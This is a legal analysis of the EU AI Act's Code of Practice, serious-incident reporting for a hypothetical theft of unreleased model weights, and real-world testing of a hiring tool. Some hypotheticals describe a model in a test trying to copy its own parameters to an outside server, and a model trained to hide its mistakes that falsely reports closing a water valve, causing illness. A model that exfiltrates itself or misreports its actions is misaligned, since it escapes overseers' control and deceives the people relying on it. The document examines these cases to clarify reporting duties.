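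Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1, published in April 2026, is a set of protocols for severe risks from advanced models. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stricter security against insiders and well-funded criminals, which also protects models before release. But it finds the new governance section thin and notes that the framework relies on Google's internal judgement with little external accountability.

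A Framework can cover the time before release in much more detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, sets separate conditions for developing a model, using it internally and releasing it. One of its tiers covers models that more than double the speed of machine learning researchers. Before developing such a model, a company would need security that stops most malicious attackers. Before letting staff use it, the company would need a documented argument that the model won't sabotage the company, with approval from a governance board and a third party. The Code doesn't prescribe any of these tiers or conditions, but a signatory could adopt them.

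### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the smaller signatories may never train a model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter won't affect them. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

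The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Signing does not create a "presumption of conformity", although CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the benefit that way (CSET, 2025).

If the company hadn't signed the Code, it would still have to notify the Commission by 15 March, but it would have no Framework due in April or Model Report in September. It could still argue that its Article 55 duties begin only at release. Once those duties applied, though, it would have to show the AI Office that its own methods were adequate, without an agreed list of measures to point to.

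In practice, the Code will probably serve as the benchmark. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers from the AI Office's August 2026 requests that the office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the approaches of companies that haven't signed. A non-signatory would be wise to compare its measures with the Code's and explain each difference before the AI Office asks.

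### Too heavy or too weak

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to CSET. A company can object that the Code asks for more than the Act does, and this objection has some basis for the months before release. A signatory has to finish its Framework by 12 April, although the articles of the Act set no such date and may not require any work on risk until September. It also has to tell the AI Office about new architectures and plans for future models, which are among its most valuable secrets. EU law requires the Office to keep this information confidential, but a company may still worry about leaks.

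Some signatories share part of this concern. In its statement on signing, Anthropic supported the Code's transparency but wanted companies to remain able to adapt quickly as the technology changes. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presented the Code as reinforcing many measures the company already had. CSET, by contrast, judged the chapter far more demanding than industry practice in 2025. Both views can be right, because a company may already have most of the procedures but apply them less strictly than the Code requires.

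The chapter addresses the complaint about burden mainly through proportionality. Scrutiny should match the risk, companies don't have to repeat assessments that are still valid, and smaller firms can write shorter Model Reports. The chapter also treats it as progress when a company achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. These provisions reduce the work, but they don't answer the objection that some of the commitments go beyond the Act.

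Other critics find the Code too weak, mostly because companies write their own standards. Two signatories could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions, each in line with its own Framework. CSET notes that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but it sees the requirement to set the criteria in advance as a safeguard, since this makes them harder to relax just before a release. CSET's own criticism of the chapter is that it gives the public too little information.

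That safeguard is limited because a signatory can update its Framework. If the July test went badly for the company, it could rewrite the tier in August. It would have to record how and why it did so, and show the AI Office the new version within five business days.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules using definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. She wants a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as what counts as safe and when a company stops testing. She slightly overstates her case when she argues that nothing compels companies to disclose these choices, since a signatory has to justify its criteria in the Framework and its decision to proceed in the Model Report. But she is right that the definitions are hard to compare, because each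 company justifies its choices in its own terms.

GovAI finds the same problem in tests for biological risk, where methods, baselines and reporting formats differ between companies. It also says these tests have focused on ordinary public releases and covered other settings, such as programmes for trusted users, less consistently. The AI Office has little insight into how companies handle worrying results before release.

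The drafters defended the chapter in a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page. They acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. The legal constraints are a fair answer to some of the criticism, because a code for complying with Article 55 can't give the AI Office powers that the Act doesn't contain. But the constraints don't explain why companies may choose their own trigger points, since the drafters could have set a minimum number of tests during training.

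According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed a more direct remedy of placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Such a team could see the July test result that same month, whereas under the Code the AI Office would normally read about it in September, when the model was already on sale.

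## A serious incident involving a model not yet released

Suppose thieves get into the company's network on 5 July 2027, eight weeks before the release, and copy the new model's parameters (its weights). The theft has harmed nobody yet, and the company still has its own copy. But the thieves can now run the model on their own machines without its safeguards, and the company can't shut down the stolen copy.

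Because the company signed the Code of Practice, it may have only five days to report the theft to the AI Office. The Act alone might not require a report.

### The Act's duty and the Code's deadlines

Article 55(1)(c), as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents. The provider must also report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days. Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for makers of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on those rules expressly excludes reports by model providers.

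Commitment 9 of the Code, by Samwald and colleagues, adds the reporting deadlines. The time allowed starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement and depends on what that involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters | 5 days |
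| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model played a part. It can miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. The Code gives several other deadlines in business days but not these, so weekends presumably count. The company has twice as long to report a death as a breach, perhaps because a breach can still be under way and a quick warning may help other companies defend themselves.

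The first report must contain the following, as far as the company knows it:

- when the incident started and ended
- what harm it caused, and to whom
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material exists that shows the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do about it
- what, if anything, the company recommends that the authorities do

If the company doesn't have some of this information yet, it notes the gap and sends the report anyway. It then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the company has noticed since the model went on sale. The company must keep its incident records for at least five years.

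An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company therefore doesn't have to recover the stolen parameters, which would be hopeless because it could never know whether the thieves had kept another copy.

### The theft on a calendar

On 8 July, an alert shows that someone has copied a very large file to an unknown device. On 12 July, the company confirms that the file contained the parameters. If the theft is reportable under the Code, the deadlines are as follows.

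| Date | What happens | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | The thieves copy the parameters | The company doesn't know yet, so no deadline is running |
| 8 July | The company sees the alert | The five days start, if it reasonably suspects a theft of the parameters |
| 12 July | The company confirms the theft | The five days start now at the latest |
| 13 July | | First report due, counting from the alert |
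| 17 July | | First report due, counting from the confirmation |
| 10 August | | First update due, if the company reported on 13 July |
| 7 September | | Second update due |
| 20 September | The company completes its corrective measures | |
| 19 November | | Final report due |

The company could count from 12 July if it gets dozens of such alerts a week and most are false alarms. It should count from 8 July if the file was the right size and came from the server that held the parameters.

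The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets a later deadline. If it discovered the July theft only in November, it would not have to report until November. It might, however, have to explain to the AI Office why its security was adequate.

The release is planned for 1 September, before the incident is resolved. The Code doesn't forbid a release in the meantime, but the company must first find the model's risks acceptable. It can no longer assume that every user must go through its filters, because the thieves can use the model without them.

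### Whether a theft is a serious incident

All these deadlines apply only if the theft is a serious incident. Article 3(49) of the Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list doesn't include cybersecurity breaches.

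The theft doesn't fit this definition well. A file of parameters in storage is a model, not a system. The theft also hasn't caused any of the listed harms, unless the company's own loss counts as serious harm to property. The parameters were expensive to produce, but the company still has them, and the Act doesn't specify whether property includes trade secrets.

This problem also affects signatories, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. On a narrow reading, the five-day deadline therefore applies only to breaches that lead to a listed harm. Even then, signatories would have five days instead of 15 to report a cyberattack that ruined a factory's machines.

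On a wide reading, the theft is reportable because the Code expressly counts it as a serious cybersecurity breach. The glossary covers access to the parameters, or their transfer out of secure storage, by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor". The damage from a stolen model usually comes later, when somebody uses it. If the company could wait for that damage before reporting, the five-day deadline would hardly ever apply to a theft. Signatories have agreed to read the Code in light of its purpose, which also favours treating the theft as reportable.

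Some of the Code's wording fits the ordinary theft of a model poorly. The deadlines apply when the model's involvement "led to" a breach, but in a theft the thieves cause the breach. The root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident, but a model file in storage hasn't produced any. The drafters seem to have been thinking partly of a model that copies itself out of the company.

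The European Commission's *Recital 115* page also supports the narrow reading. The recital covers serious incident reporting in one sentence and mentions model theft separately, among the dangers that cybersecurity should prevent. The legislators may have seen theft as a danger to prevent but not as a serious incident in itself.

The narrow reading is probably right for the Act, since the list in Article 3(49) looks complete. The wide reading is more convincing for the Code, because the drafters are unlikely to have set a deadline for reporting thefts that applies to almost none of them. Still, a company that does not report could make a serious argument based on the glossary.

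### Whether the duty applies before release

Even a theft that caused a listed harm might not be reportable in July, because the model isn't on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and that the duties in Article 55 apply to providers whose models are on the market. He finds no clear channel for reporting such incidents to the AI Office. He points out that aviation handles this better, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in certified operations.

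Küsters was writing about an AI agent that broke out of a test. The research exemption fits a burglary less well, because it covers research, testing and development activities, and the thieves are doing none of these. This only slightly helps the case for applying Article 55 in July, since one would still have to show that the company is already the provider of a general-purpose model, although it hasn't supplied the model to anyone.

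Under Recital 115, a provider should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". The recital does not require that the model be on the market. Commitment 9 of the Code is clearer, because it covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Code includes development before release.

The Commission could also argue that the model is already on the market. In September 2026, it told MLex (2026) that a developer's internal use of a model, including testing, might amount to placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't provide enough legal certainty. That argument would be hard to make here, because the company has kept the model away from its European staff. The theft doesn't place the model on the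 market, even if the thieves post the parameters online, because the company hasn't supplied anything in the course of its business.

### What the company must report

| | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the theft count? | No, it has caused no listed harm | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Does the duty apply in July? | No, only after release | Yes, throughout the model's life |
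| Report under Article 55 | None | To the AI Office, without undue delay |
| Reports under the Code | None for the theft itself | To the AI Office by 13 July, then updates and a final report |
| Report to national authorities | None | Only where appropriate, and probably not here |

A wide reading of Article 55 requires either treating the company's loss as harm to property or accepting the Code's list as a guide to the Act. National authorities probably have no role, because the Act uses "national competent authority" for the bodies that supervise AI systems and those that oversee product assessors, and no system in the EU uses this model yet. Reporting to the AI Office doesn't replace calling the police or giving any notice that data protection law requires.

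The requirements of harm and timing are separate. Suppose that on 10 August criminals use the stolen model to destroy the control computers of a European power grid, and the operator can't restore them. A listed harm has occurred, but the company could still object that its model isn't on the market. On the wide reading, the company must report within two days of learning that its model was involved.

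If the attack happens in October, after the release, the objection about timing no longer applies and the company has to report on either reading. The report would have to trace the chain of events back to July, so the AI Office would learn of the theft three months late. If the company had cancelled the release in August because of the theft, the narrow reading would never require it to report anything.

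The sensible course for a signatory is to report by 13 July. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information. A company that hasn't signed the Code has a better legal case for not reporting, but it would have to defend that decision if the stolen model were later used in an attack.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find a similar gap in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover require actual harm. Arnold and Llerena argue that model theft should be reportable even without harm, as it is under the Code on the wide reading. They also note that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. That could matter here because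 a model stolen from an American company also endangers Americans.

### Noticing the theft

The Code tells signatories to consider looking for serious incidents with the methods it suggests for post-market monitoring, which include user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and reporting forms. Post-market monitoring by definition starts when the model goes on the market, and these methods are of little use for a model that has no users. Signatories must also look at sources such as police reports, news and incident databases, and make it easier for customers and other outsiders to report problems.

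Some of these methods could still work in July. The company can search public forums for the model's parameters, or check new malware for signs that the model wrote it. But the alert of 8 July came from the company's security measures, which it must have in place before release anyway. Those measures are the more realistic way to detect the theft of an unreleased model.

The company also needs records from before the incident. The Code's recitals warn that useful information is often scattered, and that a company may lose or overwrite it before anyone knows something has gone wrong. If the company deletes its access logs after 30 days and the thieves first got in on 1 June, it will have deleted that day's logs by the time of the alert. It could then report the theft on time but never be able to explain how the thieves got in.

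### Near misses and dangerous behaviour in a test

The Code does not require signatories to report a near miss separately, but they must consider near misses when they list the risks a model could pose. A near miss may also mean they have to reassess their Framework. After release, they may have to update the Model Report if a near miss undermines their reasons for accepting the risks. If a serious incident occurs later, the report on it must include any connected pattern of near misses, but only patterns found through post-market monitoring.

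On the narrow reading, the theft itself is probably a near miss, since it could have led to serious harm but hasn't. If the company rewrote the security rules in its Framework in July because of the theft, the AI Office would receive the new version with the reasons for the change, and might learn of the theft that way. Otherwise, the Office might first read about it in September's Model Report.

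Suppose instead that nobody steals anything, but in a July test the model tries to copy its own parameters to an outside server. The testers have given it a decoy file and a simulated server, so nothing leaves the company. This isn't a serious incident on either reading. It may not even be a near miss, because the decoy could not have hurt anyone.

The company must still respond as it would to any other worrying test result. If it releases the model, the Model Report must cover the test, and must include the record of that run if the run materially helps to explain a systemic risk. If the company cancels the release, no rule clearly requires it to tell the AI Office what the model did.

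The result changes if the model gains access to the real parameters and only a blocked connection stops it from sending them. The model's behaviour is the same, but the Code's definition of exfiltration covers access as well as transfer. On the wide reading, the company would have five days to report a serious breach, while the narrow reading would treat the event as a near miss.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much an event changes the understanding of risk, so unexpected behaviour and safeguard failures would count. The decoy test would probably count too. A company might test less to have less to report. Arnold and Llerena recognise this problem and propose minimum requirements for risk assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

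### An incident that began in training

Suppose instead that during fine-tuning in June, the company uses a reward that teaches the model to hide its mistakes. Nobody notices, and the company releases the model in September without trouble. In February 2028, an assistant built on the model tells a waterworks that it has closed a valve when it hasn't, and the polluted water makes 40 people seriously ill.

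Both readings now require a report, because an AI system has led to serious harm to people's health and the model is on the market. A signatory has 15 days to report after learning of its model's involvement, or 10 days if someone dies. The company that supplied the assistant may have to report separately under the rules for high-risk systems.

The developer has to trace the cause back to June 2027. Its root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, which here include the reward. Supporters of the narrow reading can use this case to explain why Recital 115 mentions development. In their view, the word covers harm that starts in development and happens after release, but doesn't require reports about the laboratory itself.

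### The template and the reports so far

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the information Commitment 9 requires. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so the company should state this itself.

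The AI Office is not known to have published how many reports it has received. The Commission has confirmed one, about OpenAI agents that took over a disused German wiki, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent the report, and it is not publicly known which duty the report was meant to fulfil. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, write that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. They consider that incident reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be.

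According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office also covered incidents when it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether companies routinely report incidents with unreleased models or report them only when they are about to become public anyway.

### If the company stays silent

An engineer who knows about the theft can report it directly to the AI Office. Its whistleblower channel opened at the end of November 2025 to people with a professional connection to a model provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them further questions without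 learning who they are.

At first, people who used the channel had no legal protection if they broke a confidentiality agreement. Since 2 August 2026, reports of possible breaches of the Act have come under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people from employer retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*.

The uncertainty about the theft also affects the engineer, because the channel is for reporting violations of the Act. If the narrow reading is correct, the company may not have violated anything by keeping quiet in July. The Code is broader. One of its several examples of a healthy risk culture is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. This covers dismissal, demotion and lawsuits, and it applies even if the information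 doesn't concern a breach of the law. But the Code is voluntary, so this example would probably be of limited help to an engineer in San Francisco who had already lost her job.

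## A high-risk system tested in real-world conditions

The company's model goes on sale on 1 September 2027. A small software firm in Porto licenses it and builds a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Before selling the tool, the firm wants to test it on real job applicants at a Portuguese supermarket chain.

Hiring is one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the firm must follow special rules for this trial. These rules are less open to dispute than the rules for models because they specify an authority and set reporting deadlines in days. The main uncertainty is whether they have any practical effect before December 2027.

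### When a trial leaves the laboratory

Article 2(8) exempts most testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57), reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

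If the firm runs the tool in its own office on last year's applications, it is testing in the laboratory, because the chain filled those jobs long ago. If the tool recommends whom the chain should interview next week, the firm is testing in real-world conditions. A silent trial, in which the tool scores live applications but nobody at the chain sees the scores, is harder to classify. It resembles a simulation because the scores can't affect anyone, but that is no longer true once a recruiter looks at a score before deciding.

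A test that meets all the conditions of Article 57 or 60 does not count as placing the tool on the market or putting it into service. If the firm skips a condition, such as consent, it loses this protection, and supplying the tool to the chain could count as a release. The firm would then need a conformity assessment and a CE mark for a tool it was still testing.

### The plan, the approval and the time limit

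Article 60 (reprinted on artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a provider test a high-risk system before release under a real-world testing plan. The Act's bans still apply, so a plan cannot permit, for example, a tool that infers people's emotions at work.

The plan describes the trial's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. The Commission is supposed to specify its contents in more detail through an implementing act, but no such act is publicly known as of early December 2026. So the firm has to work from the definition and whatever the Portuguese authority tells it.

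The firm submits the plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the trial will take place. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, the firm can treat the plan as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law requires express authorisation. If the firm submits its plan on 10 January 2028 and hears nothing, it can start after 9 February. The rule is generous for a trial that affects people's jobs, because an understaffed authority could let a plan through without reading it. The authority can still inspect the trial later without warning.

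The firm also registers the trial in an EU database. According to *Annex IX*, the entry includes an identification number, the names and contact details of the firm and the chain, a short description of the tool, and a summary of the plan. The firm must keep the entry up to date. Only the authorities and the Commission can see it unless the firm agrees to make it public.

Article 60(4) sets further conditions:

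- The firm must be established in the EU or have a legal representative there.
- It may send data from the trial outside the EU only with appropriate safeguards. This matters if the licensed model runs on American servers.
- The trial may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months. The firm can add up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.
- People who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability must have appropriate protection.
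- The firm and the chain must agree in writing on their responsibilities, and qualified staff must oversee the trial.
- It must be possible to reverse and disregard the tool's recommendations effectively.

If the trial starts on 14 February 2028, it has to end by mid-August, or by mid-February 2029 with the extension.

The condition on reversing recommendations is hard to meet in hiring, because the chain can't easily undo a rejection once it has given the job to somebody else. It could keep the jobs open until the firm has checked the results, or have a recruiter review every rejection before sending it. The review is easier to organise, but the trial would then partly measure the recruiter's judgement instead of the tool's.

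### Consent from people who need a job

According to *Recital 141*, as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, the testing rules should help developers bring high-risk systems to market faster, but the people affected need guarantees, including informed consent.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out how the firm must obtain informed consent. Applicants must agree freely before they take part, after learning the trial's purpose and what inconvenience it may cause them. The firm must also explain how long they will take part, how to refuse or withdraw, and how to ask for a recommendation to be reversed or disregarded. It must give them the trial's identification number and a contact. The firm records the date of each consent and gives the applicant a copy.

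Applicants may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. They may also ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawal doesn't affect what the firm has already done.

Somebody who needs a job may not be able to agree to this freely, because they may worry that refusing will look uncooperative. The chain therefore also needs a way for recruiters to read applications without the tool, preferably without knowing who refused.

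Requiring consent can also distort the results, because people who expect an algorithm to treat them badly may be more likely to refuse. The trial could then miss the discrimination it should detect. If rejected applicants withdraw and have their data deleted, the firm may also lose evidence of a pattern of discrimination, although it can keep anonymous totals.

### The tool rejects disabled applicants

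By 8 May 2028, 600 applicants have taken part, 36 of whom have declared a disability. The tool has recommended rejecting 27 of those 36 (75%) and 141 of the other 564 (25%). The chain has followed these recommendations and sent the rejection letters. That day, a manager at the chain notices the difference. It seems the tool marks down gaps in a CV, and that many of the 27 had gaps because of illness.

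The firm could make this comparison only because the applicants had declared their disabilities, which are sensitive personal data. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council kept a special permission to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and moved it out of the part of the Act they postponed. They also extended the permission to providers of AI models. The firm must limit access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

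One harm that makes a malfunction a serious incident is an infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. EU employment law prohibits discrimination against disabled people, including through criteria that look neutral but put them at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. If the chain can't justify penalising gaps in a CV, the rejections infringe that law, and the trial has produced a serious incident.

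The number of applicants matters little because the definition requires harm to health, property or the environment to be "serious" but sets no such threshold for infringements of fundamental rights. As worded, it could cover a single unlawful rejection.

The firm could object that 36 people are a small group and that the rejected applicants may have lacked the skills for the job. That would justify looking closely at the 27 applications, but not waiting for a court to rule on discrimination, because a ruling would take far longer than any reporting deadline.

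If recruiters had noticed the pattern before sending the letters, there would probably have been no infringement and nothing to report. Correcting the decisions afterwards doesn't have the same effect, because an applicant whom the chain wrongly rejected in March and invited to an interview in May was still treated worse than others.

### Who reports, and by what day

A firm testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions has to report any serious incident during the test to the national market surveillance authority. Article 73 by itself covers only high-risk systems already on the market, but Article 60(7) extends it to these tests.

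According to European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. It also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement
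- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The article doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness is "applicable". Suppose the chain notices the pattern on 8 May but tells the firm only on 11 May. The deadline is 23 May if it runs from the chain's discovery and 26 May if it runs from the firm's. The firm should use the earlier date. But if its engineers conclude on 15 May that the tool probably caused the rejections, the report is due immediately. The firm can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

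A trial in several countries can have a much shorter deadline of two days if it leads to a "widespread" infringement. An infringement is widespread if, for example, the same operator commits the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at the same time, and this is likely to harm people's collective interests. If the chain ran the trial in Portugal, Spain and France and the tool discriminated in all three, the two days could end on 10 May, before the firm had heard anything. The firm should therefore require the chain to report problems the same day.

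The chain may have to report the incident itself if it can't reach the firm. Under the Commission's draft guidance, this happens when the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The Commission published the draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Act required final guidance by 2 August 2025, but no final version is publicly known as of early December 2026.

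The dates for the different versions of the example are as follows.

| Situation | Who reports | To whom | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small firm tests the tool only in Portugal | The firm | The Portuguese authority | 23 May |
| The firm tests it in three countries and causes a widespread infringement | The firm | The authorities of the three countries | 10 May |
| The model's maker built the tool itself and tests it in Portugal | The model's maker | The AI Office | 23 May |
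| The model's maker learns on 15 May that its model contributed to the small firm's incident | The model's maker, as a Code signatory | The AI Office | 30 May |

The first three dates count from the chain's discovery on 8 May. They are outer limits, so a firm that can report sooner must do so.

### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

Under Article 60(7), the firm must take immediate measures to reduce the harm, such as switching off the recommendations and asking recruiters to reread all 168 rejected applications. If it can't reduce the harm, it must either suspend the trial until it can or end the trial. It must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the tool if it ends the trial.

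The firm must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the tool in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The maker of a licensed model may replace the version on its servers at any time, so the firm should save the tool's settings and records and ask the maker to keep the old version available.

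The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and immediately notify the Commission.

*Article 76* gives the authority its powers over the trial itself. After a serious incident, it can suspend or end the trial, or require the firm and the chain to change it. It can do the same without an incident if, for example, the consent forms were inadequate. It must give its reasons and explain how the firm can challenge the decision. If the trial also runs in other member states, the authority must send its reasons to the authorities there.

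The applicants keep their ordinary legal rights. The firm remains liable under EU and national law for damage it causes during the trial, and the rejected applicants may also have claims against the chain under employment law.

### What the maker of the model hears and owes

Article 73 does not require the firm or the Portuguese authority to inform the company that made the model. The national authority has to notify the Commission, so the AI Office may learn of the incident before the company does. The company could then first hear of the incident when the AI Office asks about it.

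In practice, the firm will probably contact the company for help finding the cause. Article 25(4) requires the firm and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added AI models to the supplies listed in Article 25(4) and made breaches subject to fines. The paragraph applies to the hiring tool from 2 December 2027. The contract could require the company to provide its records of how the model handled the applications, and require both sides to tell each other about serious incidents.

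Whether the company must itself report the incident depends partly on the cause. If the firm had instructed the tool to penalise gaps in a CV, the fault would lie in the firm's design. If the model did so without being told to, it probably contributed to the incident, and the company would have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55, because the model is already on the market and presumably has systemic risk.

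The reporting duty in Article 55 covers serious incidents generally, not only those that threaten society at large, so the company could not avoid it by arguing that 27 rejections at a supermarket chain pose no systemic risk. The maker of a model without systemic risk would have to provide only the help agreed in the contract.

### If the model's maker also makes the tool

If the company itself instead built the hiring tool on its own model and tried it at the supermarket chain, the AI Office alone would supervise the tool. Under Article 75(1a), which the Digital Omnibus added, serious incident reports for such systems go to the AI Office, with the same deadlines. The law firm Latham & Watkins recommends that companies subject to both the high-risk system rules and the model rules align their reporting.

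Article 60(7) still refers to the *national* authority because the Omnibus did not amend that paragraph. But it requires the report "in accordance with Article 73", which Article 75(1a) overrides, so the AI Office is probably the right recipient. The company would probably also need the AI Office's approval for its test plan, although Article 60 mentions only the member state's authority.

The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is located. If the representative is in Dublin, the Irish authority will learn of discrimination in Portugal, but no provision expressly requires the AI Office to inform the Portuguese authority. The company would be wise to send the Portuguese authority a copy of the report.

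The penalties also differ. The AI Office can fine the provider of a system under its supervision for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, up to the same maximum as for a model provider. The Act's list of provisions that national authorities can enforce with such fines doesn't include Articles 60 and 73, so the small firm's penalty for failing to report would depend mainly on Portuguese law.

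### Testing in a regulatory sandbox

The firm could instead run its trial in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which an authority supervises the development and testing of new AI systems for a limited time. The authority also provides guidance and support, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. The firm and the authority have to agree on a plan for a sandbox trial, whereas outside a sandbox the firm designs the trial and the authority approves it, which it may do by not responding.

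The authority can also waive Article 60's conditions on maximum duration and on protecting vulnerable people. A longer trial of a hiring tool may well make sense if few people apply, but it is harder to see why an authority would waive the protection of disabled people.

The main attraction for a small firm is that the authorities can't fine it for infringing the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for damage to the applicants. If the trial reveals significant risks to people's rights, the firm must reduce them, and the authority can suspend the trial if there is no effective way to do so.

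The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some national authorities may have more resources than others and that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. Common rules would reduce this risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) says that a draft implementing act on sandboxes was before a committee of member states in December 2025. The Commission had not adopted any such act by April 2026.

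### What the Digital Omnibus changed

| Article | Change in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 57, on sandboxes | Each member state has until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have one running. The AI Office may set up an EU sandbox for the systems it supervises. The sandbox plan has to include any real-world testing plan. |
| 60, on real-world tests | The article now also covers high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Before, it covered only the listed uses, such as hiring. |
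| 60a, new | Member states may allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and machinery, under frameworks they notify to the Commission. |
| 73, on incident reports | The text is unchanged, but Article 75(1a) redirects some reports to the AI Office. |
| 76, on supervision | The authority's powers now also cover tests under Article 60a. |

The frameworks under Article 60a must include the duty to report serious incidents and most of Article 60's other conditions. They don't have to include the condition that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because some actions, such as a car's braking, can't be undone.

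The trial conditions for the firm in Porto are the same as before the Omnibus. Of the changes, the postponement of the high-risk rules could affect the firm most.

### Whether the reporting duty already applies

If the firm licensed another model and ran the same trial in spring 2027, it might not have to follow Article 60 at all, even though the rules on real-world tests and incident reports have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The postponement in Article 113, as reprinted in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers other parts of the Act, so Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* treats Article 60 as applicable from 2 August 2026.

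But these rules concern only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. When the European Commission presented its Omnibus proposal in December 2025, it said that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties for high-risk systems elsewhere in the Act have no practical effect yet, even if they formally apply. The final law replaced the proposal's flexible mechanism with fixed dates, but the Commission's reasoning still fits the law's structure. On this view, the reporting duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the hiring tool and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

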